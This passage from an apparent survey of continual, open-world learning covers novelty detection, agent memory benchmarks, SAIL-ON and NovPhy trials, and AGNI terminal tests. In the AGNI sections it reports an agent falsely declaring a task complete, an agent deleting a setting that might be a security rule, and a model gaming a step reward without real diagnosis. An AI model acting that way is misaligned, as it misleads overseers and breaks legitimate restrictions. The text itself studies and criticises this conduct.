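Besides remembering earlier guests, the robot may have to tell them apart from guests it learned later. Suppose it learned John and Mary on Monday, and David and Ms Okafor on Tuesday. In task-incremental learning, somebody tells the robot which day's group a guest belongs to, and it chooses only within that group. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all four guests without this help, as it would in a real lobby.

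Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the harder problem into two parts:

P(David | x) = P(David | x, Tuesday's group) × P(Tuesday's group | x)

The second factor depends on detection, because a guest from Monday is out-of-distribution for a model of Tuesday's group. In a constructed example, the robot is 95% sure that a guest is David if he belongs to Tuesday's group. If Tuesday's detector gives him a 90% chance of belonging to its group and Monday's gives 10%, the robot is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% sure that he is David. If both detectors give 60%, each group gets half the probability after rescaling, and the robot is only 48% sure. Good detection and good choices within each group are therefore enough for good class-incremental learning.

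They are also necessary. Suppose a classifier always gives the correct guest a probability of at least q. The sum of its probabilities for Tuesday's guests is then at least q if the person is one of them and at most 1 − q if not, so when q is close to 1, the sum is a good detector for that group. Any good class-incremental classifier therefore contains such a detector, even if its designers didn't build one separately.

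Kim and colleagues tested this on 100 classes of small images. They started with HAT, which protects the parts of a network that matter for earlier tasks, so the network forgets hardly anything. They then trained the network on each task with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated images as examples of unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly after all the training.

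| Method | 10 groups of 10 classes | 20 groups of 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| HAT, group given | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| HAT, group not given | 41.1 | 25.6 |
| HAT with CSI, group given | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| HAT with CSI, group not given | 63.3 | 54.6 |

If the system classifies an image correctly without being told its group, it would also do so when told. With ten groups, HAT therefore found the right group for 41.1/84.0 = 49% of the images it could classify when told the group. CSI raised this to 69%, which accounts for most of its advantage. Accuracy without the group was lower with 20 groups than with ten, although choosing within a group was slightly easier. This is a problem for an agent that learns novelties one at a time, because it ends up with many small groups.

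The theory has limits as a guide for open-world agents. Its detectors only have to tell the learned groups apart, so they may still mistake a dog for a guest. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), a later extension, covers inputs that belong to none of the groups. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) shows that class-incremental learning is learnable if OOD detection is, but Fang and colleagues had already proved that OOD detection is not learnable in general. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory gives designers a goal but not a method for reaching it.

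One possible improvement is to use stored examples to choose the group. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out that these examples give an agent information about the other groups that ordinary detectors lack, and they use the examples in a likelihood ratio.

### Learning without labels

If nobody is available to name a new object, the agent can still learn to recognise it as "new class 1". Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested this with their method, which buffers and groups unknown inputs. They trained the system on 1,000 classes, then showed it 5,000 images, half of them from new classes. The table gives scores for the last 1,000 images. Each score combines accuracy on known classes with how well the system's groups match the true new classes, and a perfect score is 1.

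| New classes | Images of each | No learning | Learning without labels | Learning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Learning without labels achieved 39% to 66% of the improvement that labels made possible. Part of this gain came from a filter that rejects groups whose members differ too much from one another. With 25 new classes, the filter raised the score from 0.42 to 0.50.

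The system is slow to learn rare things. It waits for 250 unfamiliar images before it starts grouping them, and a group needs at least 20 images to become a class. With 50 equally common new classes, the first 250 images contain about five of each, so a typical class reaches 20 only after about 1,000 images. A robot that photographed ten unfamiliar things a day would need over three months to collect that many. Lower minimums would speed up learning but produce worse groups.

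Mistakes in grouping can also last, because the system has no way to separate two classes once it has merged them. It can also divide things differently from people. In one test, it learned tree trunks as one class and tree tops as another, while the correct labels were species. For a robot that only has to avoid trunks, the system's classes might be more useful.

### Choosing which examples to have labelled

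A few labels can help a lot if the agent asks about the right examples. *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024) describes COUQ, a method for choosing which examples to ask about. For each class, COUQ finds the main directions in which the embeddings vary, then measures how much of an image's embedding is lost when only those directions are kept. This error, e, is usually small for members of the class and large for other images.

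COUQ first uses the error for the nearest old class to find images that are probably new, and sorts these into provisional new classes. It then scores every image again, with m as the new class to which the image seems to belong:

S(x) = min_j e_j(x) / e_m(x), taken over all old classes j

The table shows three constructed cases.

| Error for nearest old class | Error for new class | Score | What COUQ does |
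|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Gives the image the new label itself |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Treats the image as familiar |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | Considers asking a person |

With the new labels, it updates its model of each new class and scores the images again, repeating the process several times.

Rios and colleagues tested COUQ on five image collections with three frozen networks. New classes arrived in successive batches that contained two familiar images for every new one, and people labelled 1.25% of the images. COUQ's average AUROC for detecting new classes was 0.847, compared with 0.582 for the best competing method that also used labels. Without any labels, COUQ reached 0.791, compared with 0.713 for the best competing method.

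COUQ's score depended on which images it asked about. In tests with one of the networks, it reached 0.882 when half its questions were about ambiguous images and half about clearly novel ones. Asking about random images gave 0.863, and asking only about the most clearly novel images gave 0.833, probably because COUQ can already label many of the clearest cases correctly, so asking about them adds little.

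COUQ assumes that the known classes stay the same. Rios and colleagues leave open how it should handle a change in lighting while new classes appear. The greeting robot would face this problem on any evening when someone dims the lamps and a stranger walks in.

### Adapting to a sudden change in the rules

Besides learning new classes, an agent needs to learn a new policy if an action starts to have a different effect. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studies this in small simulated worlds. In one, a yellow key opens a door until step 5,000,000, after which only a blue key works. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods, which determine how an agent tries new actions.

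NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights, did well on the key task and on a walking task in which the walker's thighs became longer. In the key task, success before the change did not seem to predict success afterwards. The measure of adaptation speed counts only runs that succeeded at both tasks, so a method that often fails can still look fast.

Balloch also tested how WorldCloner adapts once its symbolic model has detected a change. WorldCloner revises any rule that an observation contradicts, such as "this key opens that door", then trains in a simulation based on the new rules. The table compares it with Dreamer, which trains in a simulation learned by a neural network, and PPO, a common method that uses no simulation.

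| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Lava becomes safe and opens a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted before PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never regained top performance |

These averages come from only three runs, so they are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The failure to find the shortcut is more informative, because an agent that has learned to avoid lava never sees its predictions fail when the lava becomes safe, so none of the methods for detecting failed predictions would help. The agent has to retest old beliefs occasionally, but only when a mistake would do little harm, as when a greeting robot tries a door that used to be locked.

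### How language-model agents keep what they learn

Most language-model agents learn after deployment without changing the model's weights. They keep the conversation history, write notes, store instructions or retrieve records of earlier work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that keeping old knowledge while learning new things does not strictly require weight updates. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the feedback agents get in ordinary work is enough for them to learn from. An agent can still store a false note or retrieve a true one in the wrong situation.

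*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such memories help on six tasks, each a series of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions, but the database changes halfway through and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

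Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without access to its earlier experience. With r₁ as the average reward with experience, r₀ without it and r_max as the highest possible, the gain is

g = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, had a gain of 25.4%. The table compares four kinds of memory for GPT-5.4. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

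| What the agent keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Extracted memories, with ten retrieved at each step | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Its own notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| A playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That seems right for the notes and the playbook, but the retrieved memories produced the same gain as the history. The tasks were also only tens of problems long, and a full history becomes harder to use as it grows. The agents often relied too much on recent problems or held on to early mistakes despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, so the results do not show whether retraining would work better.

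A lesson that is right for one kind of task can also be wrong for another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair code from several recurring families of tasks and test each proposed instruction before storing it. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the same family, its average performance was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that it never updated. The agent therefore did slightly worse with the shared memory than it did without learning anything. Choosing the right family is much like the group choice that Kim and colleagues analysed, so an agent with a good memory still needs to recognise what kind of task it has.

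A newer test suggests that long sequences of work remain difficult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures reflect general skill as well as learning, because an agent that fails one level cannot attempt the next. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt raised the median completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from the extra attempt alone.

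### How learning goes wrong

A wrong label can spread if an agent uses its own predictions as further labels. Suppose David gives his name while a courier is standing beside him, and the robot stores pictures of both men as "David". The next day it recognises the courier as David, stores more pictures of him and becomes more confident in its mistake. Rios and colleagues' results show this risk. With a few random labels from people, their classifier averaged 62.8% accuracy. Adding the classifier's own labels, chosen by common confidence measures, lowered this to between 60.3% and 61.0%, while adding those chosen by COUQ raised it to 70.2%. An agent should therefore record where each label came from, so that when it removes a wrong label it can also remove everything derived from it.

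An agent can also generalise too far from a single event. After its building is used as a polling station for a day, the robot may conclude that people without luggage want the ballot box and send the next courier to look for one. Waiting for more examples reduces this risk but delays learning. The robot could instead store the lesson with its conditions, such as the date and the voting signs, and apply it only when they recur.

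The least visible failure occurs when a detector accepts too much as familiar and so raises fewer and fewer alarms. The novelty score is the minimum over all known classes, so if the embedding stays the same, adding a class can lower an input's score but never raise it. In a constructed example, the robot mistakes 0.1% of strangers for each guest it learns. If these errors are independent, after 500 guests it accepts 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39% of strangers. Jafarzadeh and colleagues found a related problem in a classifier that extends each class halfway to its nearest neighbour, which leaves no room for an unknown class between them. They extended each class only 45% of the way to leave a gap.

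Recalibration can make the problem worse if the new calibration set contains novelties. Suppose the robot has 99 calibration pictures and adds 100 more. Twenty of the new pictures show strangers whom the robot labelled familiar because employees had dismissed them as harmless. If these 20 have the highest scores, a new picture must now score above the tenth-highest of them to raise an alarm at the 5% limit. A similar stranger has only a 10/21 chance, or about 48%, of scoring that high. The robot therefore needs separate labels for "harmless" and "familiar". Designers can also keep a fixed set of novel examples out of training and regularly check that the detector still flags them.

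### Which novelties are worth learning

The robot cannot ask about everything it sees. A simple estimate of what it gains from learning something is

net benefit = n × b − e

Here n is the expected number of future encounters, b is the loss that recognising the novelty avoids at each encounter, and e is the effort of labelling and training plus the risk to old knowledge. The figures in the table are invented.

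| Novelty | n | b | e | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David, who is staying a week | 14 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Delivery robot | 300 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 |
| Escaped exotic animal | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | −10 |
| Damaged battery | 0.1 | 500 | 20 | 30 |

The delivery robot is worth learning because it comes often, and the battery because failing to recognise one would do a lot of harm. The animal may have been the most urgent problem in the lobby, but it is the only one of the four not worth learning. How urgent a novelty is doesn't determine how useful it is to learn, so the robot should not simply learn novelties in the order it dealt with them.

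Liu and colleagues recommend ignoring irrelevant novelties. This is enough for a passer-by, who soon leaves, but a new armchair stays in the room and will trigger an alarm every morning unless the robot stores it as something to ignore.

After one sighting, the robot rarely has a good estimate of n. It can store the pictures and wait for a second sighting before asking for a label, which avoids most of the effort for things that never return. But it should ask about the battery immediately, because the next one could start a fire before the robot has learned what it is.

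## Testing whether an agent copes

A greeting robot could pass separate tests of detection, description and response and still fail when it has to do all three in one busy afternoon. To test these abilities together, researchers let an agent work normally, change something without warning, and compare its results before and after the change. The outcome depends heavily on which changes they choose and what they compare the agent with.

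### SAIL-ON's hidden-novelty trials

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested agents in trials that, like the Monopoly ones, switch from normal to novel tasks at a point the agent doesn't know and never switch back. According to the programme's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, agents in classification tasks give a score for whether the world has changed and the probability that each input belongs to each known class or to none.

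When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published their Monopoly agent's results, the testers were still keeping the details of the novelties secret from them. The testers also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* that this scale refers to both detection and adaptation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* shows how testers might set these grades. An agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missiles, and the novelty is a longer missile range. The range follows a bell curve with an average of 50 km for easy cases, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard, and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. An "easy" missile therefore outranges a "medium" one about 6% of the time, so the grades are reliable only over many trials.

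The first measure is the share of correctly detected trials, those in which the agent raises its first alarm after the switch to novel tasks. The second is the detection delay, the average number of novel tasks up to and including the one where the agent raises the alarm. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* counts only the novel instances that the agent missed, so an immediate detection scores 0 rather than 1. Both versions of the delay use only the correctly detected trials.

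In a constructed example, an agent runs ten trials. It raises a false alarm in two and misses the novelty in one. In the other seven, it raises the alarm on novel task 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8. It therefore detects novelty correctly in 70% of trials, with an average delay of 21/7 = 3 tasks.

Neither the delay nor the share of correctly detected trials means much alone. An agent that notices only the most obvious novelties will have a short delay, because the trials it failed are left out of the average. The share of correctly detected trials is even easier to inflate. Suppose every trial has between 1 and 40 normal tasks, followed by 40 novel ones. An agent that ignores its surroundings and always raises the alarm at task 41 will detect 100% of the trials correctly. The flaw shows up only in its delay, which averages 20.5 tasks if every starting point is equally likely.

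The same trials also penalise a genuine detector for occasional false alarms. If it has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each normal task, it completes the normal phase without one in only 41% of trials on average. At a 1% false alarm rate, the figure is 82%. Lengthening the normal phase therefore lowers the agent's score even if its detector stays the same. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client's documentation!* lists the percentage of trials with a false alarm as a separate measure, which helps to distinguish an agent that raises too many false alarms from one that detects nothing.

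The third measure, novelty reaction performance, covers the job itself:

reaction performance = agent's success rate after the novelty / baseline agent's success rate before it

The baseline is a different, standard agent. In a constructed example, the baseline wins 60% of its games before the novelty, while the tested agent wins 80% before and 66% after. The tested agent's reaction performance, the official measure, is 66/60 = 110%, which makes the novelty look harmless. But the agent kept only 66/80 = 82.5% of its own earlier success rate. A report needs both ratios, because the first shows whether the agent is still good enough by an outside standard and the second shows how much the novelty reduced its success rate.

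An average also hides how quickly an agent recovers. SAIL-ON therefore measured both overall and asymptotic improvement, the latter based on performance after the agent has had time to adapt. Suppose an agent fails the first 10 of 40 novel tasks, then passes 80% of the remaining 30. Its overall success rate is 24/40 = 60%, the same as that of an agent that passes 60% throughout and never improves.

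Most of these scores give no credit for stopping safely, but the fighter jet's score is 1 for destroying the target, 0.5 for abandoning the mission and 0 for losing an aircraft without destroying the target. Attempting the mission therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of success exceeds 50%. The score for abandoning determines how cautious an agent should be, so testers should set it according to how much harm a failure would do.

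### NovPhy: Angry Birds with altered physics

Gamage and colleagues applied this kind of test to physical reasoning in NovPhy. They used Science Birds, the version of Angry Birds that HYDRA also played, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They combined one novelty from each of the eight SAIL-ON levels with five kinds of problem, such as rolling or dropping an object onto a pig. In each of the 40 combinations, the player had to work with the novelty and find a different solution from the normal one.

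This design tests adaptation well but, as its designers acknowledge, it makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual shot has stopped working. Testing detection properly also requires trials in which something has changed but the old solution still works.

Forty-seven people took part, none of them experienced players. They correctly detected 96% of the novelties and took an average of 1.07 tasks to do so. Datalab, the best of the four programs that had to detect novelties themselves, detected about 45% and took about 8 tasks. The comparison slightly favours people, because they had at most four normal tasks in which to raise a false alarm, while the programs had up to 40. Pig Shooter, a program that only aims at pigs, had the shortest delay of the programs, about 5 tasks, but detected only 15% of the novelties. A program that shot at random detected 28%.

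The table shows the percentage of tasks passed towards the end of the trials for six of the novelties. The adaptive agent is a learning agent with an added component for adapting to novelty, and its designers told it when each novelty began.

| Novelty | People | Adaptive agent | Same agent without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for a pig or block | 95 | 79 | 65 |
| A fan that blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 6 |
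| Magnetic wooden balls | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| A storm after the first bird | 76 | 21 | 27 |
| Slingshot on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity upside down | 92 | 1 | 0 |

The adaptive agent got its two near-zero results because it aimed with a trajectory planner that assumed normal conditions and that it could not change. With the fan and the magnetic balls, it did about as well as people, but people's results cover the last two of only four novel tasks, while the agent's cover the last 20 of 40. All these agents date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

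When a current of air pushed objects up more strongly than before, human players sometimes had to adjust their aim only slightly. In those trials, people who noticed the change did no better than those who didn't. An agent can therefore adapt without detecting a change, and a test that scored only whether the agent flagged the change would miss that adaptation.

An agent that leaves the simulator can report novelty where there is none. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose planning system came from a simulation in which every change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the world. At sea, such a system may report discrepancies constantly and keep replanning until the robot drifts off course. The robot worked in open water only after its developers simplified the sensor data. Testers should therefore include trials with realistic noise and no novelty.

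### Strategies that cannot adapt

An agent may keep its score after a novelty because the change happens to suit it. In NovPhy, the agent that could not learn still passed 65% of the tasks with new colours. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li examined this effect in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026), using game strategies that never change.

Kejriwal and colleagues first used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 6 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. They had 30 strategies play each other for 100 rounds per pair, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets.

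One measure of a novelty's disruptive impact is the average absolute difference between each strategy's score against each opponent before and after the change. In a constructed example with three strategies, A's score against B falls from 0.7 to 0.4, B's against C falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and A's against C stays at 0.5. The impact is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

Multiplying every payoff by 100 was a large change, but it did not affect the results because the same choices were still better. Cooperative strategies gained a large advantage when cooperating with a defector had a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator. The average scores of the strategies that always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the payoffs. Scores varied much less for Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

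Kejriwal and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it may follow from the scoring. The number of rounds in which Tit-for-Tat defects while its opponent cooperates can differ by at most one from the number in which the reverse happens. The two players therefore end with nearly equal points whatever the payoffs are, so Tit-for-Tat's score stays close to 0.5 without any special ability to handle change.

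The second game was two-player poker, with ten strategies and five rule changes. Making the players swap hands before showing them changed a strategy's share of the money by an average of about 0.09, and limiting players to going all-in or folding after the first shared cards changed it by about 0.07. The other three changes had less effect. A player that acted at random had the highest average robustness, but the robustness formula averages the scores after the novelty without subtracting the scores before it, and the random player was already strong. Under the normal rules, it won 76% of the money against one of the two most elaborate strategies.

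These scores also cannot show a change that harms everyone. One player's gain in score is always the other's loss, so the average over all strategies is 0.5 before and after any novelty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, both players can do well or badly together, but the scores don't reflect this.

The study is still a useful warning about baselines. Testers should run a copy of the agent that cannot adapt on both the normal and the novel tasks. If the copy does as well as the full agent on the novel tasks, the full agent's score there is not evidence of adaptation.

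### AGNI: breaking one assumption

Language-model agents do such varied work that testers cannot easily list the changes that would matter. An arbitrary change may make no difference to an agent's strategy or may make the task impossible. *When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, introduces Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), a method that avoids both problems. AGNI is for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal, and it alters each task in five steps.

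1. Find a working strategy. GPT-5.5 attempts the ordinary task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. List the assumptions. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and notes what they took for granted about the files, the available tools, the permissions and the way the system responds.
3. Break one assumption. For example, AGNI makes a folder read-only. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.
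4. Check the new task. An adapted solution must succeed, the original one must fail, and at least one of eight new attempts by GPT-5.5 must succeed.
5. Check for adaptation. Every successful attempt must show that the agent dealt with the change, and no attempt may cheat.

In one task, the agent has to count the lines containing "ERROR", "WARNING" and "INFO" in some log files. AGNI saved the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns zero for each word without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the files, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but repeated the search and concluded that the words were not there.

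The researchers gave seven models five attempts at each task. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts on three sets of tasks. The last column is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the success rate on ordinary ones.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Ordinary | Altered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 63% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 59% |
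| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 71% |

The drop is evidence that a good score in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee adaptation. It doesn't estimate how often agents fail after ordinary software updates, because AGNI obstructs a working strategy every time. The size of the drop also depends on the tasks, which the researchers selected to cover a range of difficulties.

The next table shows each model's results on the Endless Terminals tasks. The last column gives the percentage of attempts at altered tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach at least once.

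| Model | Ordinary | Altered | Share kept | Repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 28.1% |

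GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ordinary tasks but more than 12 percentage points worse than either on altered ones. The ranking is less reliable for GPT-5.5 because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once, which favours it, but also designed the obstacles around GPT-5.5's strategies, which disadvantages it. The obstacles affected the other models too, since agents used the altered component in 91% to 99% of attempts, and at most 2.7% of successes avoided it.

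More reasoning often helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

To find out how much of the drop came from not knowing about the change, the researchers added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on what to do. On the Endless Terminals tasks, this recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. That is about 22 of the 30.7 points lost on average. The other 9 or so reflect how much harder the task is under the changed conditions, even when the agent knows about them.

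An agent that reads about the change beforehand can plan for it from the start instead of having to diagnose a failure or abandon a strategy halfway through, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents mostly fail to notice changes. The researchers therefore had a GPT-5.5-based judge read the attempts at altered tasks and mark how far each one got.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
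| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy and got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the novelty about equally often, but Grok-4.20 diagnosed it much less often. A correct diagnosis also seems to matter even when the agent finds a way past the obstacle. After revising its strategy, Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time if it had diagnosed the change first and 20% of the time if it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Diagnosis may not fully explain these differences, since agents probably diagnose easier problems more often.

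The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of its settings, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 without reasoning. The judge could rely only on the agent's visible text and actions, so it may have missed changes that the agent recognised but didn't mention or act on. The general pattern still fits the rest of the evidence. The models that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on ordinary ones, while those that adapted badly took less than one extra turn. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 built a login service, saw that the finished file existed and stopped. It never started the program, which would have failed immediately because AGNI had overridden its database setting.

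### Training on altered tasks

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Each version of the training used 8,000 tasks. The table shows success on Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the training data.

| Training | Ordinary | Altered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
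| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half altered from other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half ordinary, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| As above, with labelled intents | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

In the last version, the model had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Asking for these labels after training on the paired tasks raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%.

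Ordinary training widened the gap in success rates between ordinary and altered tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points, but the model's success rate on altered tasks stayed at 20% of its rate on ordinary ones. The model improved at the tasks, but its ability to handle changes stayed proportionally the same. The gap can grow simply because the success rate on ordinary tasks rises, so testers should report both the gap and the proportion of success retained.

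Another training method, ECHO, also teaches the model to predict what the terminal will print. A model trained this way on ordinary tasks alone scored 68.7% on ordinary tasks and 26.3% on altered ones. GRPO with altered training tasks scored slightly higher on altered tasks but lower on ordinary ones. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model notice when that output is wrong. An obvious next experiment is to combine ECHO with altered training tasks.

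Rewarding particular steps helped much less. With a reward for trying a new fix after a diagnosis, the model labelled a command as diagnosis or revision soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The reward depended on labels and visible command patterns, so the model could earn it without finding the real cause of a failure. Two other rewards left success on altered tasks almost unchanged, at 38.0% and 38.8%.

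It is also unclear how far the gains carry over to other tasks. AGNI produced both the training and the test changes, so the model may have learned which kinds of change AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source, success on altered tasks nearly doubled, but only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### What success in AGNI leaves out

A GPT-5.5 judge gave the changes in 72% of AGNI's altered tasks at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility. GPT-5.5 also designed the tasks, so people should check their realism before anyone relies on that figure.

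A more serious limit is that AGNI treats each obstacle as something to get past. One change stopped a package installer from searching its online index, and the successful agent deleted the setting responsible. That was right in the test, but on a company's computer the same setting might be a security rule, which the agent would violate by deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operational rules, and they suggest testing whether agents respect access limits. Such tests should include obstacles that the agent must leave alone and report to a person, because training that rewards only getting past obstacles could teach an agent to ignore legitimate restrictions.

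The researchers also say that their results do not show that agents adapt reliably in very long tasks, in open-ended use or when several things change. Each altered task breaks one chosen assumption, although the installer task nearly has two faults because the installer itself was already broken. In one attempt, GPT-OSS-120B repaired the installer but still could not install anything. It attributed the failure to the Python version without checking and reported the task complete. After repairing one fault, an agent may too readily explain away evidence of a second.

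### Two changes at once: a four-condition test

To measure how well an agent handles two novelties, A and B, together, testers need four versions of each task: one with neither, one with only A, one with only B and one with both. Without the two single-novelty versions, they could not tell whether a low score came from the combination or from one difficult novelty. The success rates in this table are invented.

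| | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Without B | 84% | 54% |
| With B | 60% | 25% |

If the effects simply multiplied, the agent would keep 54/84 of its success under A and 60/84 of what remained under B. Its expected success rate with both changes would be

84 × (54/84) × (60/84) = 38.6%

If the losses in percentage points added up instead, the expected rate would be 84 − 30 − 24 = 30%. The actual rate is 25%, so the combination is harder than either rule predicts. A result of 35% would be less clear, because it is worse than multiplying predicts but better than adding predicts. Testers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

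Tests also need enough tasks. With 50 independent attempts in each condition, the shortfall of 13.6 points from the multiplied prediction has a 95% margin of about 18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 attempts, the margin is about 9 points. Five attempts at the same task are less informative than one attempt at each of five tasks, because some tasks are consistently easy or hard.

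Two changes together can also make a task impossible even if each one alone leaves it solvable. Suppose an agent can read a price list from either of two folders. Change A blocks the first folder and change B blocks the second. The agent can work around either change but not both, so failing when both are present wouldn't show that it adapts poorly. Testers therefore have to repeat AGNI's solvability checks for every pair.

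If the pair is solvable, the agent may still fall short because it has trouble telling the changes apart, stops after dealing with one, or runs out of turns. Testers can separate these causes by rerunning the condition with both changes, once with a description of the changes and once with a higher turn limit. If the description raised success from 25% to 60%, for example, the main difficulty would be finding out what had changed. If it raised success only to 28%, the main difficulty would be doing the task under both changes.

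The result can also be better than expected. The waxed floor and the stronger motor in the earlier example cancelled each other out, so a robot could do as well with both changes as with neither. Its high score would not show that it had understood either change. Testers can check this by removing one change partway through the trial and measuring how long the robot takes to recover.

To tell whether an agent dealt with novelties in the right order, testers have to measure the loss that accumulates while it works. Success rates are not enough. In the lobby with the animal, the device and the liquid, the robot eventually handles all three whichever it chooses first, so every order would count as a success. The best order loses 73 units and starting with whatever does the most harm per second loses 94, so the test should record 21 units of avoidable loss for a robot that does the latter.

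One such trial is not enough, because a robot that always clears the device first would get the best score by luck. If the testers lower the device's loss from 4 to 0.5 per second, the best order becomes the animal, the liquid and then the device, with a loss of 62.5. The robot that always starts with the device would lose at least 69.5.
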